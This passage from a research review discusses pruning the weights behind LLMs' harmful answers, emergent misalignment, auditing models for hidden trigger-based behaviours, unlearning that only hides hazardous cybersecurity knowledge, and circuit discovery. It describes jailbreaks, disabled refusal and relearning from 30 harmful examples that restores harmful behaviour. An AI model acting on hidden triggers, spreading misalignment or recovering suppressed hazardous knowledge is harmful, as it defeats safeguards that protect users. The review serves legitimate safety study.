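The researchers tested this with harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to some requests that models learn to refuse, such as those about insider trading. The original Llama refused 2.3% of these questions and the pruned one refused 70.1%. After pruning, the Qwen models still answered most of them, but the smaller one began with an apology 73% of the time and the larger one 46%. Neither had apologised before pruning.

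Orgad and colleagues think this happens because the pruned weights are organised around the topics a model has learned to refuse. That is plausible, but it also means the weights separate harmful answers from harmless ones less cleanly than the general benchmarks suggest. The pruned Llama would be nearly useless to a financial adviser.

### Two controls

To check that the choice of weights mattered, the researchers pruned a random set that matched the original in the number of weights and the distribution of their magnitudes within each weight matrix. Random pruning changed neither harmfulness nor general ability. This rules out the number of removed weights as the cause, but the control is easy to pass because very few weights in a large model matter individually.

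In a second, stricter control, the researchers left the top-ranked weights in place and pruned the next group in the ranking. This also reduced harmfulness, but less than pruning the top-ranked weights did, and the difference was largest under the strongest attack and in the Qwen models. In Llama, it did more damage to instruction following. The ranking is therefore informative, but no sharp line separates the weights that support harmful answers from the rest.

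### From malware to hate speech

A model might have a separate mechanism for each kind of harm, or a single mechanism for all of them. To find out, the researchers scored weights using only one category of request, such as malware, and tested the pruned model on another, such as privacy violations. They first removed requests that belonged to both categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. Pruning for one category substantially reduced harmful answers in almost all the others.

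The researchers also measured how much the selected weights overlapped in each layer, using the Jaccard index (the number of weights two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them). The index was substantial for pairs of harm categories and almost zero between a harm category and trivia questions.

This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same weights for different harms, but it does not show that those weights represent harm as such. They might support something else the answers have in common, such as complying with the kind of request the model usually refuses. The refusals of harmless financial questions fit that interpretation at least as well.

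### Factual knowledge does not come apart

If B-TAP could isolate any ability, its success with harmful answers would reveal little about how models organise them. To test this, the researchers applied it to factual recall, scoring weights on the models' answers to 1,000 trivia questions. No setting isolated factual recall. In all three models, the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion to factual accuracy.

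Part of this was to be expected, because the classifier scores specific answers higher and a model that has lost its facts can give few specifics. But pruning for harmful answers left most factual recall in place.

The result also agrees with Shone and Dunlap's findings on single facts. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, they had to change between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the fact, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). When they changed the neurons used to recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It had apparently lost the author but kept enough related information to choose another Latin American writer.

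### How training changes the trade-off

Orgad and colleagues propose that safety training makes the ability to produce harmful answers separable from other abilities, by concentrating it in a smaller set of weights that other tasks do not need. They call this mechanistic compression. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, pruning could reduce harmfulness by up to 92.2% without lowering the TriviaQA score by more than five points. In the version without chat training, the largest reduction under the same condition was 47.5%.

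The researchers could study OLMo 3 7B, an open model, more closely because they could test it after each stage of training. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness with a drop of no more than ten points on TriviaQA. They used a jailbreak for both columns, and for the second they also disabled the model's ability to refuse.

| After this stage | Refusal possible | Refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
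| Pretraining | 47.1% | Not tested |
| Mid-training | 54.7% | Not tested |
| Training on long texts | 77.6% | Not tested |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| Preference optimisation | 98.0% | 94.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.1% | 95.6% |

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, pruning worked mainly by making the model refuse more, so most of the benefit disappeared once refusal was disabled. Pruning also impaired the harmful answers themselves, but only after preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour one answer over another.

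The change between those two stages is large, but the later model has also had more training of every kind. A comparison with Mistral 7B gives limited evidence about the cause. Its chat version learned to follow instructions without explicit safety training, and with refusal disabled, pruning reduced its harmfulness by only 39.7% for the same loss in performance. Size also matters. Harmful answers did not separate at all in the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that only a controlled training experiment could establish what causes the separation.

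### Producing harm and recognising it

A model that cannot write malware may still need to recognise a request for it. Orgad and colleagues compared four abilities: producing harmful answers, refusing requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and answering yes or no to whether it is harmful. The pruned models refused nearly everything that mentioned harm, including requests to explain it, so the researchers supplied the first words of each answer to test what the models could still do.

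| Measure | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen 14B, original | Qwen 14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests recognised | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |

Most of the understanding survived, but the paper's word "intact" understates the damage. The pruned Llama misclassified 32% of harmless requests as harmful, up from 2%, which is far too many for a content filter.

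Conversely, disabling refusal leaves the ability to produce harmful answers in place, which is why jailbreaks work. However, one way of disabling refusal damaged Qwen's explanations of why requests are harmful. Qwen still wrote fluently, but it said that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

The two abilities also differ in where their weights are located. The researchers could disable refusal by changing weights in five to seven consecutive layers, or 11 to 16% of each model. For harmful answers, pruning weights in any one quarter of the layers did not reproduce the full effect, and in the Qwen models even half the layers were not enough. The few weights behind harmful answers are therefore spread widely across the layers, so pruning them does not work by disrupting the process at a single point.

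Pruning a model's ability to detect harmful requests sometimes damaged other abilities too. When the researchers tried this on Llama, its factual recall and coherence declined along with detection.

### Pruning before bad advice spreads

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in other areas too. For example, a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to money. Orgad and colleagues tested whether this spread also depends on a small set of weights. They used 6,000 examples each of bad advice on medicine, extreme sports and finance.

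1. Fine-tune a model on 5,000 examples of one kind.
2. Have it answer the prompts of the other 1,000.
3. Use those answers to score the weights, and prune the original model, before any fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tune the pruned model on the 5,000 examples and ask it open-ended questions.

An answer counted as emergent misalignment only if a judge model rated it both misaligned and coherent, and if it was not about the subject of the fine-tuning. Without the last condition, bad financial advice in reply to a question about making money would have counted as misalignment spreading to new subjects, even when the model had been fine-tuned on bad financial advice.

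Pruning reduced these answers for all three kinds of advice, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. In most cases, pruning weights found with one kind of advice also reduced the spread from another. Random pruning had no such effect. Pruning weights chosen for harmful answers helped only occasionally, so complying with harmful requests and emergent misalignment seem to be largely different problems. The evidence for a shared mechanism is narrower here than for harmful answers, because it comes from eight open-ended questions, each in two formats. In one case, pruning for extreme sports made Qwen 14B noticeably worse at programming.

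Pruning a model before fine-tuning can work only if fine-tuning would have used the pruned weights. Shone and Dunlap provide independent evidence of such reuse. They compared neurons before and after fine-tuning and found that new behaviour relies largely on neurons whose functions were already set during pretraining.

The researchers then used this to look for hidden behaviour. According to 凤凰网, Claude Opus 5.5 audited 58 fine-tuned models three times each, without being told what they had learned. It identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it had only the models' outputs, and in 61% when it also had the main directions of change from fine-tuning. Adding neuron readings raised this to 75%. One model was trained to bring up Israeli food only if the year was 2027, which none of the audit prompts mentioned. With the neuron readings, the auditor identified this behaviour in all three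 audits. The researchers already knew the correct answers, which nobody would in a real audit.

### Necessary but not sufficient

Orgad and colleagues do not claim to have found a complete mechanism for harmful answers. If they keep only the selected weights and set all others to zero, the model collapses, because a harmful answer also requires grammar, facts and everything else an ordinary answer does. The selected weights are therefore necessary but not sufficient, and in circuit terms, the pruning experiment tests something like completeness rather than faithfulness.

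Pruning does not delete the model's knowledge either. When the researchers trained the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples, most of the harmful behaviour returned. Thirty examples could not have taught a model the contents of answers on so many subjects, so the information must still have been there. Even fine-tuning on harmless instructions brought back some of the harmful behaviour. After this training, the pruned Qwen 32B scored 0.15 on direct requests, compared with 0.22 for the original model trained the same way.

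Harmful training only partly restored the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers. A judge model rated from 1 to 10 how useful the answers would be to someone with bad intentions. The original models had a median score of 9 after the same training, and the pruned models tended to score lower. Some answers had numbered steps and the right vocabulary but no usable content.

The usual classifier was poor at detecting this. When asked for a poem in praise of the Holocaust, the original model wrote one, while the pruned model condemned the genocide. The classifier scored the condemnation as more harmful (0.47) than the poem of praise (0.36). Similar errors could also affect the paper's other results, though this one makes pruning look less effective than it was.

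### Knowledge that only looks forgotten

Orgad and colleagues aimed to impair an ability without removing the underlying knowledge. Machine unlearning has the more ambitious goal of removing the knowledge itself. Shone and Dunlap tested public models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

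In the standard test, the model chooses A, B, C or D. Some of the unlearned models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers instead compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. 凤凰网 reports that 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. Recognising an answer among four is easier than producing it unaided, but a model that had lost the knowledge should have done little better than chance.

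Analyzing neurons helped show two main ways that knowledge was hidden in the models. In some models, including those that did best on the standard test, text about cybersecurity acted like a backdoor trigger and disrupted later computation. In others, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and was suppressed shortly before the output. Training had raised the activations of neurons that respond to all kinds of text, usually by a factor of 3 to 50.

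Interventions supported this account. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their former state moved some suppressed answers back to first place. For two other methods, removing a single direction from the activations raised the share of correct answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Neurons may not be the best units for explaining a model, but they were good enough here to locate the suppression. The nine models that passed the probability test are harder to judge, because they may have lost the knowledge or merely hidden it better.

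Other tests have reached similar conclusions by examining models' answers. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then asked about others that could not be inferred from those. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which changing the questions and using strategic prompts exposed information that had seemed forgotten on standard tests.

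B-TAP might therefore make a model harder to misuse through prompts alone, but it offers much less protection for open models, whose users can train them further. Orgad and colleagues present their results as insight into how models work, not as a ready-to-use defence.

### Pruning to save space

Compression removes far more weights than B-TAP does, and it aims to leave behaviour unchanged. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested whether it spares what matters most to the model. They removed 20 to 60% of the weights from three models with one to two billion parameters, using two criteria, the size of the weight alone and its size multiplied by the typical size of its input. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the original and pruned models and looked for features with closely matching directions in both.

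Rare features survived far better than common ones. After the researchers removed the smallest 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 14.6% of the most common fifth. They suggest that common features share their weights with many other features, so deletions are more likely to disturb them.

To test whether the features that survived compression were more important, they switched off the 100 features with the best matches and the 100 with the worst, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The two groups had about the same effect, so surviving compression is no sign that a feature matters to the output.

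Some of these matches may result from how the autoencoders were initialized. Borobia and colleagues consider the matches genuine because 50 to 80% of features matched between the original and lightly pruned models, whereas autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starts shared only about 1 to 4%. But if the autoencoders for the original and pruned models started from the same random values, some rare features could match simply because training had hardly changed them. That would also help explain why a match is such a poor indicator of a feature's importance.

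The number of weights removed is also a poor predictor of the damage. Orgad and colleagues could delete tens of thousands at random without a measurable effect, but they cite 2025 work by Mengxia Yu and others that identified single "super weights" whose removal can wreck a model. Deleting one would presumably stop useful answers as well as harmful ones. B-TAP's scores on ordinary text are meant to protect such weights, but a linear estimate may be badly wrong for a weight with so large an effect.

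## One task, many circuits: repeating the search

Pruning weights can show that a behaviour depends on them without showing how the model produces it. A circuit is meant to explain this, but calling it the mechanism assumes that no other circuit would have passed the same tests. Researchers have checked this assumption by listing every candidate circuit in tiny networks and by repeating the search in larger ones. Both approaches found many circuits for the same task, and researchers disagree about what this implies.

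### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit by running it with everything else removed, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time.

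They then tried to interpret each circuit by assigning every neuron a logic gate that fits its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total. Such readings can describe quite different computations. For example, XOR can be written in two ways:

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

When both inputs are 1, the intermediate steps are both 1 in the first formula and both 0 in the second, but the final answer is the same.

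One can also start with an algorithm and look for neurons that act as its variables. To test a match, the experimenter changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the neurons, and checks whether the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, at least one for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five, and no network in this size comparison had only one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number.

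These counts are high partly because the test was easy. XOR has only four input combinations, and a circuit passed if it got them all right, even if the network could work without that circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit would not solve the problem, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Méloux and colleagues also point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation.

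### Stricter tests

A stricter test should leave fewer candidates. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three such tests to six published circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the prompts. In the independence test, the score of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's score. In the minimality test, removing any edge from the circuit should have a larger effect than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

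| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Name completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is strict, since a circuit that scores even slightly below the model on every prompt fails it. Shi and colleagues stress that the circuits found in trained models are still far from random. Some are evidently larger than necessary, because removing 20% of the edges from two of them made little difference.

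Redundancy can make it impossible for any circuit to pass all three tests. In the earlier example, where either a or b is enough to produce the output, a circuit with only a fails the independence test, and a circuit with both fails the minimality test. A failure may be due to how the model works rather than a poor search.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search on a task that requires only copying. Each prompt has five words, then a target word, then ten unrelated words, then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the model's training data, so the task is the same whether the words are rare or common. A control condition mixes the bands in proportion to frequency.

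The researchers ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models chose the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every condition, but the smallest did so only 30 to 67% of the time, so its results are less reliable.

At first sight, the circuits seemed to specialise by word frequency. In the largest model, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped by 38.5% on average (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit), and circuits from different bands by 36.6%. The difference was small but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were also bigger.

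To test whether these differences mattered, the researchers started with a core of edges found in all five conditions. They added edges specific to one band and measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the others:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the same condition

In the largest model, the edges raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on other bands, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency was 81%, in the smallest model. If the edges had specialised, they should have helped much less on other bands.

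This result may be weaker than it looks, because the test probably added every edge outside the core, including many that other bands share. The paper describes the added edges as those found in only one condition, but it also reports that such edges contribute almost nothing, and in all five models the gain matches the whole gap between the core and the full circuit.

Comparing whole circuits avoids this problem. In the largest model, the circuits averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition and 86% on the others. But circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the edges in the others.

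### A core that most runs share

The edges found in all five conditions were not enough for the task, achieving only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in the largest model. But edges found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters.

Interchangeable edges would explain this. Suppose three edges can carry the same signal and each search keeps one at random. Every circuit then needs one of them, but the circuits are unlikely to all have the same one, so their strict intersection usually contains none of the three.

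Repeated runs on the same band also varied in this way. In the largest model, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs. Yet the circuits kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of their usual accuracy on prompts from the other runs. Someone who found only one circuit could not tell which edges were stable. Keeping the edges found in most runs raised accuracy by about five points.

A smaller replication on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with a transfer efficiency of 94 to 99% between bands matched for word length. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger on this task, so the size difference seems specific to copying.

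### Swapping activations between bands

All these comparisons depend on circuits that ACDC found. The researchers also tested the full models by patching the residual stream at the last token from one prompt into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by no more than 0.4 percentage points.

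These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was always a late one, such as layer 23 of 24 in one model. By then the model may already have copied the answer to the last position, and two different mechanisms could write it there in the same form. The test therefore shows that later layers can use the answer from any band, but it is weaker evidence of how earlier layers found it.

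### A model with two known rules

A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected one had it existed. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to follow two rules, with a cue at the start of the prompt indicating which to use. The model had to copy a word from the prompt under one cue, and ignore the prompt's earlier words and use a memorised table under the other. In six models, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that using the table depended on MLPs.

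The search distinguished the two rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. Using a circuit on the wrong rule gave 57.7% accuracy, while choosing randomly between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The transfer efficiency was about −6%, so the extra edges for one rule did not help with the other.

This control shows that the method can detect mechanisms that give different answers. But if a model had two separate ways to copy the same word, the circuit for either one would work on every frequency band. High transfer is therefore evidence against specialisation by band, but it can't show that there is only one way to copy.

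### What happens to the other edges

How well a circuit appears to work also depends on which edges the test keeps. An edge-level test keeps only the edges the search selected. A source-level test keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the search selected any of them. If 50 components each have 100 outgoing edges and the search selects one from each, the edge-level test keeps 50 edges and the source-level test keeps 5,000.

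Bayat Makou and colleagues applied both tests to the core found in all five conditions. In the largest model, the core scored about 12% with only its own edges and 85 percentage points higher when its components kept all their outgoing edges. Even in the smallest model, the difference was 22 points. The source-level test can be reasonable for testing claims about which components matter, but it hides missing connections and makes different circuits look equally complete.

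### Penalising reused edges

Repeating a search may understate how many circuits exist, since similar runs tend to find similar solutions. Chen and colleagues therefore added a fourth term to DiscoGP's loss, which penalises reusing the edges of earlier circuits:

L_overlap = (1/|E|) Σ σ(lₑ), summed over edges e in the earlier circuits

Here |E| is the number of edges in the full graph, and σ(lₑ) is close to 1 when the search is likely to keep edge e and close to 0 when it is likely to drop it.

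This search produced the two name-completion circuits in GPT-2 small mentioned earlier, which both always chose the right name. Circuit A had 1,158 edges and circuit B had 1,289, but they shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Their components overlapped more, at 64.2%, so the circuits differ mostly in how those components connect. A pair of circuits that differed only in the random starting point had an edge overlap of 18.5%.

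Chen and colleagues conclude that such circuits are "already present and active during standard model operation", unlike backup heads, which take over only after damage. Their own ablation makes this doubtful. Removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, but the model then chooses the right name only 46% of the time. Either B can't work without the 96 shared edges, or the other remaining edges interfere with it. In both cases, the model can't use B as an independent route when A is gone.

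### Three edges that count names

Chen and colleagues then ran the search 20 times. Only 11 of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in every circuit. The researchers take this as evidence against a common core, but those 11 edges alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time, so a very small overlap can include most of what is needed for the task.

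A search within the 11 edges found three that scored 86.7% by themselves. They form a single path:

input → MLP 0 → value of head 10.7 → output

Head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found, so the full model normally uses it to lower the logit of the right name. Zero ablation offers a likely explanation for how it can produce the right answer here. With no input to its query or key, the head should attend equally to every earlier token. If each occurrence of a name lowers that name's logit by c, then for the Mary and John prompt

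change for "John" = −2c and change for "Mary" = −c

"Mary" gains a lead of c only because "John" occurs twice. This would solve the task by counting names, without using the S-inhibition heads or attending to the right name. The weights come from the model, but the head does not perform this computation in an ordinary run.

This illustrates what an optimiser can build when a search sets all other edges to zero. The optimiser can choose among more than 32,000 edges and doesn't have to keep any component working as it does in the full model. The same freedom let earlier searches find circuits in an untrained speech model and for a task with nonsensical answers.

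The three edges are also harder to do without than Chen and colleagues suggest. When they banned all three, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the mixed prompts. It succeeded only when they separated the prompts by name order. But within a single order, the right answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could succeed using position alone.

### A looser goal allows more circuits

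Chen and colleagues also found varied circuits with Edge Pruning, which replaces what it removes with activations from a counterfactual prompt rather than zeros, so zero ablation cannot be the only source of variety. The circuits could differ more when they had to reproduce less of the model's behaviour. The two least similar circuits for name completion had an overlap of 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but 6.4% when they only had to choose the right name.

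The type of ablation also mattered. ACDC tests the heads in each layer in an arbitrary order, which the researchers varied between runs. With counterfactual activations, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 edges appeared in every run. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, but only 302 appeared in every run.

### A counting argument

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that multiple circuits should be common. They assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to the output on a given prompt, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. They then divide the possible outputs into boxes of width δ. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits must fall into the same box and give nearly the same outputs. The number of boxes is at most

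(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D

where s is the number of edges in a circuit, B the largest contribution of any edge, and D the number of output scores across all prompts.

For example, there are 252 ways to choose 5 edges out of 10. With B = 1 and δ = 0.1, one output score has 101 boxes, so some circuits must share a box. With two scores there are 101² = 10,201 boxes, which is more than the number of circuits, so sharing is no longer guaranteed.

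Similar outputs give the same answer when the top token's lead is large enough. For example, if the top token leads by 1.0 and no logit changes by more than 0.4, it still leads by at least 0.2. If a single box contains enough circuits, some pair of them must also have low overlap.

The argument's assumptions fit these circuits poorly. Its model leaves out normalisation, and contributions are unlikely to be additive when a search removes about 96% of the edges. The counting also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, so their agreement with the full model has to be assumed separately.

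The guarantee doesn't extend to ordinary test sets either. The proof treats each component's output as one edge, which gives GPT-2 small 12 × 13 = 156 edges and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even with three boxes per prompt, 99 prompts would give 3⁹⁹ boxes, more than the number of circuits. Low-overlap circuits may still exist, as the experiments found, but this count doesn't guarantee them.

### When tied scores look like agreement

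Overlap between circuits can be misleading. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In a simple example, the model has proofs of p and of q and must prove "p and q".

Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero. For each model, they ranked the attention heads by number of selected connections and kept the top ten. The two lists had an average overlap of 0.666. But many heads were tied, and tied heads were ranked by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.028.

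Each model has 1,024 heads. If all of them had the same score, breaking ties in a fixed order would select the same ten heads in both models and give an overlap of 1, even though the scores contained no information. Most of the apparent agreement came from numbering the heads the same way in both models.

The result also depended on which parts of the circuits were compared. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, about the same as the 0.155 expected from a random baseline that took the scores into account. A high overlap can also be close to chance. Repeated extraction from one model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between connection groups, but random groups of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77 at 75% sparsity.

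The low overlap between the dense and sparse models may reflect real differences, since this comparison is between two models and not between repeated searches in one. Sheng and Fu got clearer evidence from an ablation. For proofs that combine several rules, they removed the circuit parts that did not appear in the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse model, accuracy on the combined proofs fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed above 99%.

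### One mechanism or several

Repeated searches may find several circuits for one task for two main reasons. The model may have one mechanism that each search captures imperfectly, with different extra or interchangeable edges, or it may have several mechanisms that can each do the task. Good accuracy and low overlap between the circuits fit both explanations. A search can also assemble a circuit that the model does not use.

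Ablating the circuits in the otherwise intact model could separate these cases, provided that the experimenter leaves their shared edges in place. For circuits A and B, the simplest predictions are:

| If the model has | Remove only A's own edges | Remove only B's own edges | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working routes | Still correct | Still correct | Fails |
| One route, in the shared edges | Still correct | Still correct | Still correct |
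| One route through A, with B assembled by the search | Fails | Still correct | Fails |

Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that they lack this evidence. Their results support the claims that extraction is noisy and that multiple subgraphs are valid, but only targeted ablation of several circuits could show that a model has independent routes. In most of their 75 tests, removing a whole circuit reduced accuracy to zero, but this also removed any edges the circuit shared with others.

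The same is true of Chen and colleagues' circuits. Removing all of A, including the 96 edges it shares with B, gave 46% accuracy. Restoring those shared edges would test whether B can do the task inside the model. The removed edges should take their values from counterfactual prompts, since setting them to zero could damage the model for unrelated reasons. The prompts should also include both name orders, so that the model can't get the answer from position alone.

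Backup heads complicate the first row of the table, because a route that was idle before the ablation could take over and look like a second working route. Denoising along A's own edges and then, separately, along B's can help rule this out. If each set restores the answer by itself, both carried enough information before anything was removed.
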